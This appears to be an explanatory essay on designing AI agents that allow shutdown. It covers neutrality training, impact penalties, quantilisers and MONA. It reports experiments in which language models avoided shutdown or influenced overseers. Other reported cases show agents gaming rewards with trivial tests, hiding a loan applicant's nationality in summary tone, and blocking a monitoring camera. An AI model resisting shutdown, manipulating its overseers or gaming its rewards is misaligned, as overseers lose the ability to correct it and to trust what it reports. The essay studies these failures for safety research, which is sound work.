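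This argument doesn't yet apply to the workshop example, because locking the door makes a length of ten steps certain. The POST-agent therefore has no preference between locking and working, and might lock the door at random. Suppose instead that even when the door is locked, there is a 1% chance after each step that somebody gets in and switches the agent off. Then every length from one to ten steps is possible whether the agent locks the door or works.

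| | Working throughout | Locking first |
|---|---|---|
| Parts if the agent is on for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Parts if it is on for five steps | 5 | 4 |
| Parts if it is on for ten steps | 10 | 9 |
| Chance that it is on for all ten steps | 39% | 91% |
| Average number of parts | 6.51 | 8.56 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of parts locks the door. A POST-agent compares the two plans at each length, finds that working produces one more part every time, and leaves the door alone. It would do the same with a hundred steps.

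Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. For example, an investment that pays off late is worse at short lengths and better at long ones. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger property, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its utilities at the different lengths, using weights the designer can set, and ignores its own effect on how likely each length is. It acts like a person who is certain that they can't change their chance of dying at any moment. If the weights match the real chances with the door unlocked, the agent won't build the machine that takes seven steps, though the compensated agent would.

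Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents violate independence as well as completeness. He assumes that their preferences among lotteries over histories of the same length satisfy all four axioms.

### Where neutrality fails

Neutrality prevents an agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting would make it less effective at its task. If the agent could work equally well with its back against the door, it would make the same number of parts there however long it ran, and neutrality wouldn't stop it from blocking the door. If the light were better by the door, it would work there for the light and keep everybody out by accident. Thornley's example is a factory that happens to stand on top of the only shutdown button. He recommends having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

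Neutrality also applies only to what the designer defines as shutdown. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so that a neutral robot still has a reason to avoid being hit by a car. Suppose visitors to the workshop would pull the plug instead of using the switch. The signal never arrives, so all histories count as the same length, and the agent locks the door to keep the visitors out and make more parts.

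An agent can also get around neutrality by making a successor. Starting the spare machine that nobody can switch off gets the agent eight more parts at every length, so it does. Thornley argues that the easiest way for an agent to make successors is to copy itself, and the copies would also be neutral. Making a capable successor with different preferences would probably require training it, which would give the agent its own alignment problem. These arguments don't help in the workshop, where the spare machine is already available.

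Thornley also describes a neutral agent that arranges its resistance in advance. The agent will have made $2 before step 3. There is then a 50% chance that it makes nothing more and shuts down at step 4, a 40% chance that it shuts down at step 3, and a 10% chance that it survives until step 4 and makes another $3. Building a robot to protect itself would raise this last chance to 40%. The added profitable histories would raise the average among those that end at step 4 from $2.50 to $3.33, while histories that end at step 3 would still yield $2. The agent therefore builds the robot. Thornley expects this to be rare, since such commitments use resources and an agent that can't make them has no reason to resist once it knows what has happened.

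Training may also only partly succeed. Suppose the agent is mostly neutral but gives some weight to the true expected number of parts. With the unreliable lock and ten steps, it locks the door once that weight exceeds about 33%, but with a hundred steps, 2% is enough. A gap without limits avoids this problem, but a slightly imperfect gap can fail over a long job in the same way as slightly imperfect compensation.

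### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues tested the training method on a small grid with three coins and a button. Each run lasted four moves, or eight if the agent stepped on the button. The best it could do was collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 3 in a long run. The agent did 64 runs in a row in the same grid. Its reward for a coin of value c was

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

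Here i is the number of the current run, N is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at that length. They set λ to 0.9, so after two long runs, another long run earns 0.9 times the basic reward and a short run earns 1.11 times. The agent couldn't remember its earlier runs, so it couldn't alternate. Its best policy was to choose a length at random and then get the best coin it could.

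Each agent received two scores. Usefulness is the amount it collects as a share of what was available at the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is, from 0 if it always chooses the same length to 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried the method on neural networks. They trained the networks on 976 grids with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 unseen grids. They also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice questions about such grids and tested it on a thousand new questions. The table compares these agents with agents trained on an ordinary reward.

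| Experiment | Ordinary reward: usefulness | Ordinary reward: neutrality | New reward: usefulness | New reward: neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley and colleagues, one grid | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Cullen and colleagues, PPO | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Cullen and colleagues, A2C | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Cullen and colleagues, language model | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

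The method trains agents to choose randomly between lengths, and they keep doing so in new grids. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that it also made the neural networks more useful in new grids, and they suggest that the random choices helped to prevent overfitting. The ordinary agents did better on the grids used for training.

The designer doesn't need to know the value of m exactly. In a separate test without this correction, Thornley and colleagues varied the value of one coin from a hundredth to a hundred times that of the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. But 0.5 is a fairly low threshold, since an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time reaches it.

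These scores don't measure whether an agent resists shutdown, which Cullen and colleagues tested more directly with 100 prompts where the language model could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer reduced oversight and gave a higher expected reward overall, but leaving the overseer alone gave a higher reward at each length. The model trained on an ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the model trained to be neutral did so 47% of the time. The reduction is large, but a neutral agent should never choose to influence the overseer. The model trained to be neutral behaved more as if it were choosing at random between two lengths, as it had learned to do.

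*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports later results for two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. Training roughly halved the average probability that they would do so: Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, influencing shutdown was Qwen's most likely choice on 59% of the prompts and Llama's on 53%. After training, the figures were 1% and 0%. A model that always gave its most likely answer would therefore almost never interfere, but one that interfered with probability 0.30 at each of ten independent opportunities would have a 97% chance of interfering at least once.

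All of these experiments are small. The argument for neutrality depends on how agents choose between lotteries, and Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of Neutrality+ to future work.

### Is it worth the cost?

Thorstad objects that POST-agents perform badly when they could do more good by staying on. He compares them to someone who reasons that they'll be better off not having paid their taxes whether or not they go to jail, which ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In one of his grids, an agent can extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins. A neutral agent extends its run only half the time, however many extra coins are available, so the loss has no upper limit.

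Thornley had already replied to the charge of bad reasoning. The tax-dodger prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, but a POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a longer history, so it isn't overlooking anything it cares about. This reply doesn't address Thorstad's complaint about performance, because the owner does care how long the agent runs.

Thornley's own example shows how large the loss can be. An agent can earn its owner $1 legally or steal $2. If it stays on afterwards, it makes another $100. The chance that it is shut down before it can make the $100 is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. On average, working brings in $100 and stealing brings in $3. But stealing brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, and can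 repeat this whenever it does something reckless. That works only if the reckless act does damage that people can tolerate.

The loss in the workshop is different, because the builder accepted it so that they could still switch the agent off. The thief's owner gets nothing in return for the lost $97, since an agent that worked honestly could also have allowed shutdown.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify these costs. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has interfered with its shutdown button. But Thorstad argues that a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers, just as his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster, and it gives an agent that respects people's wishes another reason to obey. Thornley intends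 POST-agency as a backup in case training fails to produce such respect. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of doing everything we want and still heed an emphatic warning.

The experiments Thorstad discusses give some support to both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that telling three models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Thorstad concludes that clearer requests may solve much of the problem.

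Clearer requests help only if they reach the agent. The workshop agent that values parts locks the door at the first step, before anyone has asked it to stop. Even if it would obey every request it heard, it would still have a reason to keep out people who might ask it to stop, unless it also cared that they wouldn't want the door locked.

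## Penalising side effects and limiting effort

An agent that avoided changing anything beyond its task would leave the door unlocked without anyone asking. A designer could try to build one by giving it a goal and charging it for its effects on the world. Its utility then has the form

U = task utility − L × impact,

where the weight L is how much task utility the agent will give up to avoid one unit of impact. The attraction is that a single general penalty might replace an endless list of things not to do.

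### How much to charge

Suppose each part finished in the workshop is worth 1, and finishing a part or locking the door adds one unit of impact. Waiting scores 0. Working throughout yields 6.51 parts on average, so it scores 6.51(1 − L). Locking the door first yields nine parts and ten units of impact, so it scores 9 − 10L.

| Steps | Working throughout | Locking first | Weights at which the agent works and leaves the door alone |
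|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.51(1 − L) | 9 − 10L | 0.713 to 1 |
| 20 | 8.78(1 − L) | 19 − 20L | 0.911 to 1 |
| 100 | 10.00(1 − L) | 99 − 100L | 0.989 to 1 |

If the weight is below the range, the agent locks the door, and if it is above 1, the agent does nothing. The lower limits are the same as for shutdown compensation because, for an agent that is never idle while it is on, a penalty of L for each act is equivalent, apart from a constant, to a reward of L for each step lost to shutdown.

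The range narrows because this measure counts the parts, which the builder wants, as well as the unwanted lock. If it counted only locks, the designer could set the weight as high as they liked. But a designer who knows that locks are the problem can forbid them, and an impact penalty is meant for effects that nobody thought to list.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, hope that the weight on the penalty can separate the two kinds of effect. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, while a robot making an omelette should break the eggs, although both breakages are irreversible. Breaking the vase saves only a little time, but the omelette can't be made without breaking eggs, so a suitable weight rules out the first and allows the second. This works when unwanted effects bring small gains. In the hundred-step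 workshop, however, locking the door is worth 89 parts, so a weight that allows the robot to break the eggs may also allow the agent to lock the door.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider finding the weight by starting with one so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that a small reduction could take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. At a hundred steps, a designer who lowered L from 1.02 to 0.98 would skip the whole safe range.

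They also recommend capping the task utility, so that the AI can't accept a large penalty in exchange for an even larger gain. A cap does stop the range from narrowing. If only the first six parts count, working yields 4.69 of them on average and locking first yields all six. The agent then leaves the door alone for any L between 0.57 and 1, whether it has ten steps or a hundred, but the builder never gets a seventh part.

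### What counts as impact

Almost anything an AI does moves some atoms, so a measure of impact has to ignore most differences. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI runs with the world in which nobody ever managed to turn it on. The designer picks millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai, in the hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. If V is a full set of values for these facts and X is the event that the AI is turned on, one version of the penalty is

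R = max | P(V | X) − P(V | not X) |,

the largest change in the probability of any set of values.

An agent with this penalty can violate independence. Suppose the only fact on the list is which of two candidates wins an election, and each has an equal chance without the AI. If the AI rigs the election for a particular candidate, R is 0.5, whichever candidate it is. If it tosses a coin and rigs the election for whoever the coin picks, R is 0. So it ranks rigging the election for one candidate equal to rigging it for the other, but prefers a gamble between the two to either. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that R isn't a utility function, and worry that an AI able to modify itself would change a goal of this sort.

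Krakovna and colleagues measure what the agent makes harder to reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount of at most 1, and the maximum is over policies. With γ = 1, this is the best achievable probability of ever reaching y. Relative reachability compares the current state s with a baseline state b:

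d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all states y and |S| is the number of states. It is the average loss of reachability. An older measure looks only at whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, which makes breaking a hundred vases no worse than breaking one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. Their method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, gives the agent the reward

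R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Here R(s, a) is the task reward, λ is the weight of the penalty, Q_i(s, a) is the best expected score on auxiliary goal i after action a in state s, and ∅ is doing nothing. The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost anything, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from escaping.

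These agents maximise an altered reward, so they can still satisfy all four axioms. How well the alteration works depends on what the states or auxiliary goals describe. The table gives the penalty for each act at the first step in the workshop, relative to waiting and without discounting. One measure uses each possible final state as a state to reach, the other uses it as an auxiliary goal worth 1, and both are averages over these states.

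| What the final states record | Relative reachability: locking | Relative reachability: first part | Attainable utility: locking | Attainable utility: first part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Number of parts, and whether the door is locked | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

If the states record only the number of parts, relative reachability doesn't penalise locking the door, because locking it makes no total harder to reach. It does penalise making a part, because the agent can't return to an empty bench. If the states also record whether the door is locked, locking it gets a larger penalty than making a part.

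Even then, no weight on relative reachability makes the agent work at every step and leave the door unlocked. Above a weight of 11.6, the first part isn't worth its penalty, and below 15.7, locking first beats working throughout. The agent incurs the penalty for locking only once, and each part then incurs a smaller penalty, because the states with an unlocked door are already out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value being able to reach, but then somebody has to know which states those are.

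### Letting the wanted effects through

Armstrong and Levinstein try to exempt the wanted effect from the penalty. Suppose people want stock-market advice that will make them rich, and will announce in a year whether the advice was good. The AI compares only worlds in which they announce that it was good. It must leave the world looking like one where they got rich on a lucky tip from a random source. This requires success to be reasonably likely without the AI, since otherwise the comparison is with a very strange world.

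They also describe two AIs that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each works out one coordinate and counts its impact only in worlds where the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right coordinate changes very little. When both AIs are on, the laser deflects the asteroid. The arrangement fails if either AI can see that the other is running. It also illustrates the danger that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact.

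### What to compare the world with

Every impact penalty needs a baseline, which raises the familiar problem of defining what counts as doing nothing. Even where that is clear, as in the workshop, the choice of baseline can give the agent new reasons to interfere.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was at the start. But other people change the world too, and an agent penalised for every difference from the baseline has a reason to stop them. If visitors to the workshop left parts on the bench, the agent could reduce its penalty by locking the visitors out. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid in which a conveyor belt carried sushi past the agent to a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a goal square. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt.

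The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another grid, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of a belt and break. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalised for as long as the real vase is intact. After collecting its reward, it therefore puts the vase back on the belt to let it break.

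Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each act with waiting at the same step, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. The penalty for a change applies only once, when the agent makes the change, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. However, this penalty can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, waiting wouldn't save it, so the breakage is part of the baseline and the agent is never penalised for it.

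The same problem can make escaping shutdown look harmless. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to still be on after the tenth step in the workshop. Locking the door makes this certain. An agent that waits now can still lock the door at the next step, so it has a 90% chance of staying on, and the one-step comparison gives locking an effect of only 0.1. If the agent kept waiting, its chance would be only 35%, and the effect of locking measured against that would be 0.65. Both groups therefore extend the comparison by imagining that the agent does nothing for a while after the act.

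That remedy doesn't help when doing nothing is disastrous, as it is for an agent driving a car round a bend. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash that follows from doing nothing would have spilled it anyway.

### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues ran each combination of measure and baseline twenty times and scaled the results so that 1 was the best behaviour and 0 the bad behaviour. An agent without any penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi grid and 0.98 in the vase grid. Adding a penalty with a badly chosen baseline lowered both scores to 0, so a penalty can be worse than none. In a third grid, where the shortest route leaves a box stuck in a corner, the agent without a penalty scored 0. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well in all three grids.

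Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight in a way that makes these results look better than a designer could expect in practice. For each penalty and grid, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score, which already took the side effects into account. The experiments therefore show that a good weight existed, but not how to find it without knowing which side effects to look for.

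Turner and colleagues used five grids, some of them the same, and a single default weight of 0.67. They drew thirty reward functions at random as auxiliary goals. Every agent in the table except the one without a penalty could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

| Agent | Keeps the crate out of the corner | Doesn't bump into the person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Doesn't block the pallet |
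|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A version of AUP that learned without a model and compared only one step ahead disabled the off-switch, as the workshop calculation would suggest. Reaching the goal ended the run, and with it the chance to achieve any auxiliary goal, so reaching it was worth 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate, although none was specifically about the crate. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to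 achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve many others.

These grids have at most dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, which has billions. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells. Its side effects are disturbances to green cells, which its reward ignores. The AUP agent had one auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network that compressed what the agent saw into a single number. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

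| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A cruder penalty on every difference from the starting grid caused fewer side effects than AUP when the agent had to remove cells and when it had to create them among more green cells. But where cells appeared at random, the cruder penalty usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, so these results don't show how cautious the agents would be on new levels. During training, they gradually raised the penalty's weight to 0.1. In a separate test, raising it to 0.5 made the agent more cautious,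 and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

Later work builds on these choices. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only harmful effects. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, criticise AUP for offering no principled way to set the penalty's weight, and adjust a similar penalty during use according to how often things go wrong. That suits errors people can notice and survive, but an adjustment comes too late once the agent has locked everyone out. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have studied the side effects of language-model agents mostly in evaluations.

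### Settling for enough

A designer could also leave side effects out of the utility function and limit how hard the agent tries. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. If an average of six parts is enough, both working throughout, which averages 6.51, and locking the door first, which averages 9, are acceptable. The agent's preferences don't favour either plan, so its safety depends on how it breaks ties. With a target of seven, every acceptable plan involves locking the door.

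A target also doesn't rule out strange plans. One commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) pointed out that a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of ten paperclips, which is enough for a satisficer with a target of nine. Capping the utility of each outcome would avoid this, but an agent whose utility stops rising at six parts is still an ordinary maximiser, and without an impact penalty it locks the door to make sure it gets all six.

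The version with a target for the average is not coherent. With a target of six, it is indifferent between seven parts for certain and nine for certain. If each plan instead has an even chance of success and otherwise yields nothing, the averages are 3.5 and 4.5. Both are below the target, so an agent that tries to get as close to the target as it can prefers the second plan. Adding the same chance of failure to both plans has turned indifference into a preference, which violates independence.

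Armstrong's own argument concerns agents that can rewrite themselves. A maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer would in its place. Becoming a maximiser is therefore an easy way for a satisficer to reach its target, and may be easier than working out a complicated plan. A commenter illustrated this with a game show. Sally has a target of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss she gets eight, and if she wins she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine and average 8.5, whereas a maximiser would refuse them and average 9, so she can meet her target only by rewriting herself.

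Other commenters replied that Sally needn't rewrite herself if she can choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, as an agent following Petersen's rule does. That is right, but in this game she would choose the maximiser's plan. They also pointed out that a satisficer whose target is already within reach has no reason to change. So the title claims too much, because a satisficer needn't want to become a maximiser, though nothing stops it from becoming one. The workshop agent with a target of six ranks working throughout and starting the spare machine as equally good, so it could do either.

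### Sampling from what people already do

Jessica Taylor, who gave the twitching robot its steep discount, proposed a different limit, the quantiliser. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, gives her example of a maximiser that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as a record of what human traders do. It ranks these plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability.

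Let γ(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution. The quantiliser picks a with a probability of at most γ(a)/q. So for any harm c(a) that is never negative,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is, which is an advantage over a penalty on listed effects.

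Suppose the trusted distribution is a record of people doing the workshop job, and one worker in a thousand locked the door before starting work. Those workers made the most parts, so they all fall within the best 1%. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 therefore locks the door 10% of the time, and with q = 0.001 it always does. At q = 0.01 it makes at most 6.76 parts on average, compared with 9 for the maximiser. The quantiliser also can't use a method that nobody in the record used, however good it is.

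The guarantee is useful only if harmful acts are rare in the distribution. The agent that picks its acts at random locks the door 83% of the time, so a limit of 100 times that rules nothing out. Even rare disasters become likely over many jobs. If people cause one in every million jobs, the quantiliser may cause one in every ten thousand, which gives a 63% chance of at least one over ten thousand jobs. The designer must also apply q to whole plans, because picking from the best 1% at each of ten steps could multiply the harm by 100 each time, or by 10^20 in all. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy about as efficiently as an ordinary optimal one. Even so, the reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

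A quantiliser doesn't maximise expected utility over outcomes, since it deliberately picks at random among plans that it ranks differently. Taylor showed that it does maximise expected utility subject to a constraint on cost. If no plan may have a probability above γ(a)/q, an agent does best by starting with the top-ranked plan and giving each plan as much probability as the limit allows, which is exactly how a quantiliser chooses. Its restraint therefore comes from a rule and not from its preferences. Like the agent with a built-in rule against locking the door, a quantiliser might remove the rule, but at most 1/q times as often as the people in the record would have.

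## Useful work from agents that judge acts instead of outcomes

A quantiliser still ranks plans by what they lead to. A designer could instead have the agent judge only its next act and leave the consequences to somebody else. Suppose an overseer in the workshop rates every act the agent could take next. The agent takes the highest-rated one and gets no credit for ratings at later steps. If the overseer rates working above waiting, and waiting above locking the door, the agent works at every step and never locks the door, which is what the builder wanted.

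This agent makes 6.51 parts on average, compared with 9 for an agent that values parts, a loss of 28%. In a hundred-step job it makes 10 parts instead of 99, a loss of 90%. All of the loss comes from leaving itself open to being switched off, so whether it matters to the overseer depends on who switches the agent off and why. She loses nothing she wanted if people switch it off because they need no more parts or because the parts are coming out wrong. Accidental shutdowns do lose parts she wanted, but she can make them rarer by limiting visits. If she cuts the chance of a visit from 10% to 1% per step, the agent makes 63 parts in a hundred steps without locking anything.

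### Acting on approval

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed agents like this in 2014 and called them approval-directed. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available act after long consideration, then takes the act with the highest expected rating. At chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist, so Arthur plays only as well as the weaker of himself and Hugh. To address this limit, Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improving both together.

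Hugh has to use the rating scale carefully. Suppose Arthur can drive over a bridge or take a detour. He thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best act and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. To prevent this, Hugh has to rate the detour above 0.99 even when the bridge is sound, so that the ratings reflect how bad a collapse would be. Judging acts still requires someone to weigh the consequences, and here Hugh does it.

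It also matters which rating the agent seeks. If one of the acts in the workshop is to press "excellent" on the overseer's rating pad, an agent that wants a high rating to appear there will press it. Arthur instead asks how Hugh would rate the act if it hadn't happened, and Hugh would rate tampering with the pad very low. A commenter objected that a powerful enough search would still find some act whose description alone would brainwash Hugh into approving it. Christiano replied that Hugh should be smarter than the process that generates the options, and that the danger is greater when the agent searches over long sequences of acts than over single ones.

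Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage in an agent that judges acts than in one with goals. If Hugh is apathetic and rates acts carelessly, the agent will be half-hearted but won't work against him. That seems right about deliberate harm, but the agent could still do harm by accident. If the overseer in the workshop gave every act the same rating, the agent would choose at random and lock the door 83% of the time.

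### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. Shah, whose essay separated coherence from goals, is the senior author. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the act a in state s that maximises its reward now plus the rewards it can expect later. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, drops the later rewards and has the agent maximise

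I(s, a) + A(s, a),

where I is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's judgement of how much the act will help later on. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off in the distant future, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

Suppose the overseer in the workshop has forgotten about the door and gives 1 for working and 0 for anything else. Ordinary training adds up the ratings, so locking first totals 9 and working throughout totals 6.51, and the agent learns to lock the door. With MONA, the agent compares only the immediate ratings, 1 for working and 0 for locking, so it chooses to work. The method's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to notice the problem.

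Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general version. An agent has an incentive to control anything through which its act can affect its reward. Under ordinary training this includes every later state and reward, while under MONA it includes only the state the act directly affects and the two rewards for the present step. A MONA agent therefore still has a reason to make the overseer overrate its current act, but no reason to prepare a deception that would raise its reward later.

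They tested the method in three settings, using the same rewards for MONA and for ordinary training.

- *Programming.* A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the problem, and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on separate tests that it never saw.
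- *Loans.* The same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that smuggled nationality into the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA model's didn't change.
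- *Boxes.* An agent on a small grid earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, and the MONA agent pushed in one box.

The loan experiment shows a model coordinating its two steps to exploit a reward, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring taught the model to be secretive. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the model also hid nationality in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentioning it. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start. A fourth experiment, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to collude, but it didn't, so MONA had nothing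 to prevent.

### How far ahead the agent may look

MONA can have the agent add up rewards over any number of steps, from one to the whole job. In the workshop, where working is rated 1 and anything else 0, locking the door increases the total rating only over six steps or more. An agent that counts five steps or fewer therefore never locks it, even in a job of a million steps. A gradual discount can have the same effect. If each rating counts three quarters as much as the one before, the agent leaves the door alone however long the job is. These margins don't shrink as the job gets longer, unlike the margin of an agent that gets a fixed reward for always waiting.

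The box experiment followed a similar pattern. Agents that looked only a little way ahead did what the designers wanted, while those that looked further blocked the camera. When the overseer's judgements were noisy, agents had to look further ahead to do the job, but some settings still produced good work without cheating. A shorter horizon is not guaranteed to be safer in every environment, because a short-sighted agent can carry out the first half of a bad plan by accident and then be close enough to the end to plan the rest.

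The protection also depends on how the overseer judges acts. Suppose she rates each act by the total number of parts she expects if the agent works from then on. She rates working at 6.51 and locking at 9, so the agent locks the door even though it doesn't look ahead itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on forecasts of this kind does at least as well as the worker the overseer has in mind, and that with ideal foresight it does as well as any agent could. This is evidence that MONA can be useful, as they argue, but if the overseer's forecast counts only parts, the gain includes the extra parts the agent makes by locking the door. To prevent this, she has to value being able to get in at more than 2.49 parts in the ten-step job and more than 89 in the hundred-step job. She could instead rank working first regardless of the forecast, but the agent would then lose the benefit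 of her foresight.

Her forecast mustn't depend on what the agent's acts actually lead to, either. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers rated each summary by passing it to a fixed copy of the model and scoring that copy's decision. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the profitable answer, and the summaries conveyed nationality again. An overseer who consulted a prediction market could have the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and bid up the price, and she would approve the summary without knowing why it was good. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the final result and rewards each act accordingly is doing ordinary training. The researchers recommend that she predict how useful an act will be without observing its results.

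As a result, a MONA agent can't learn good ideas that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would have rated the move poorly, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of that time because they thought people could still catch and correct most cheating.

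*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) covers the case where the overseer is a learned model. The table combines the original project's published results for neural networks in the box experiment with Heath's best run.

| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Does the intended job |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

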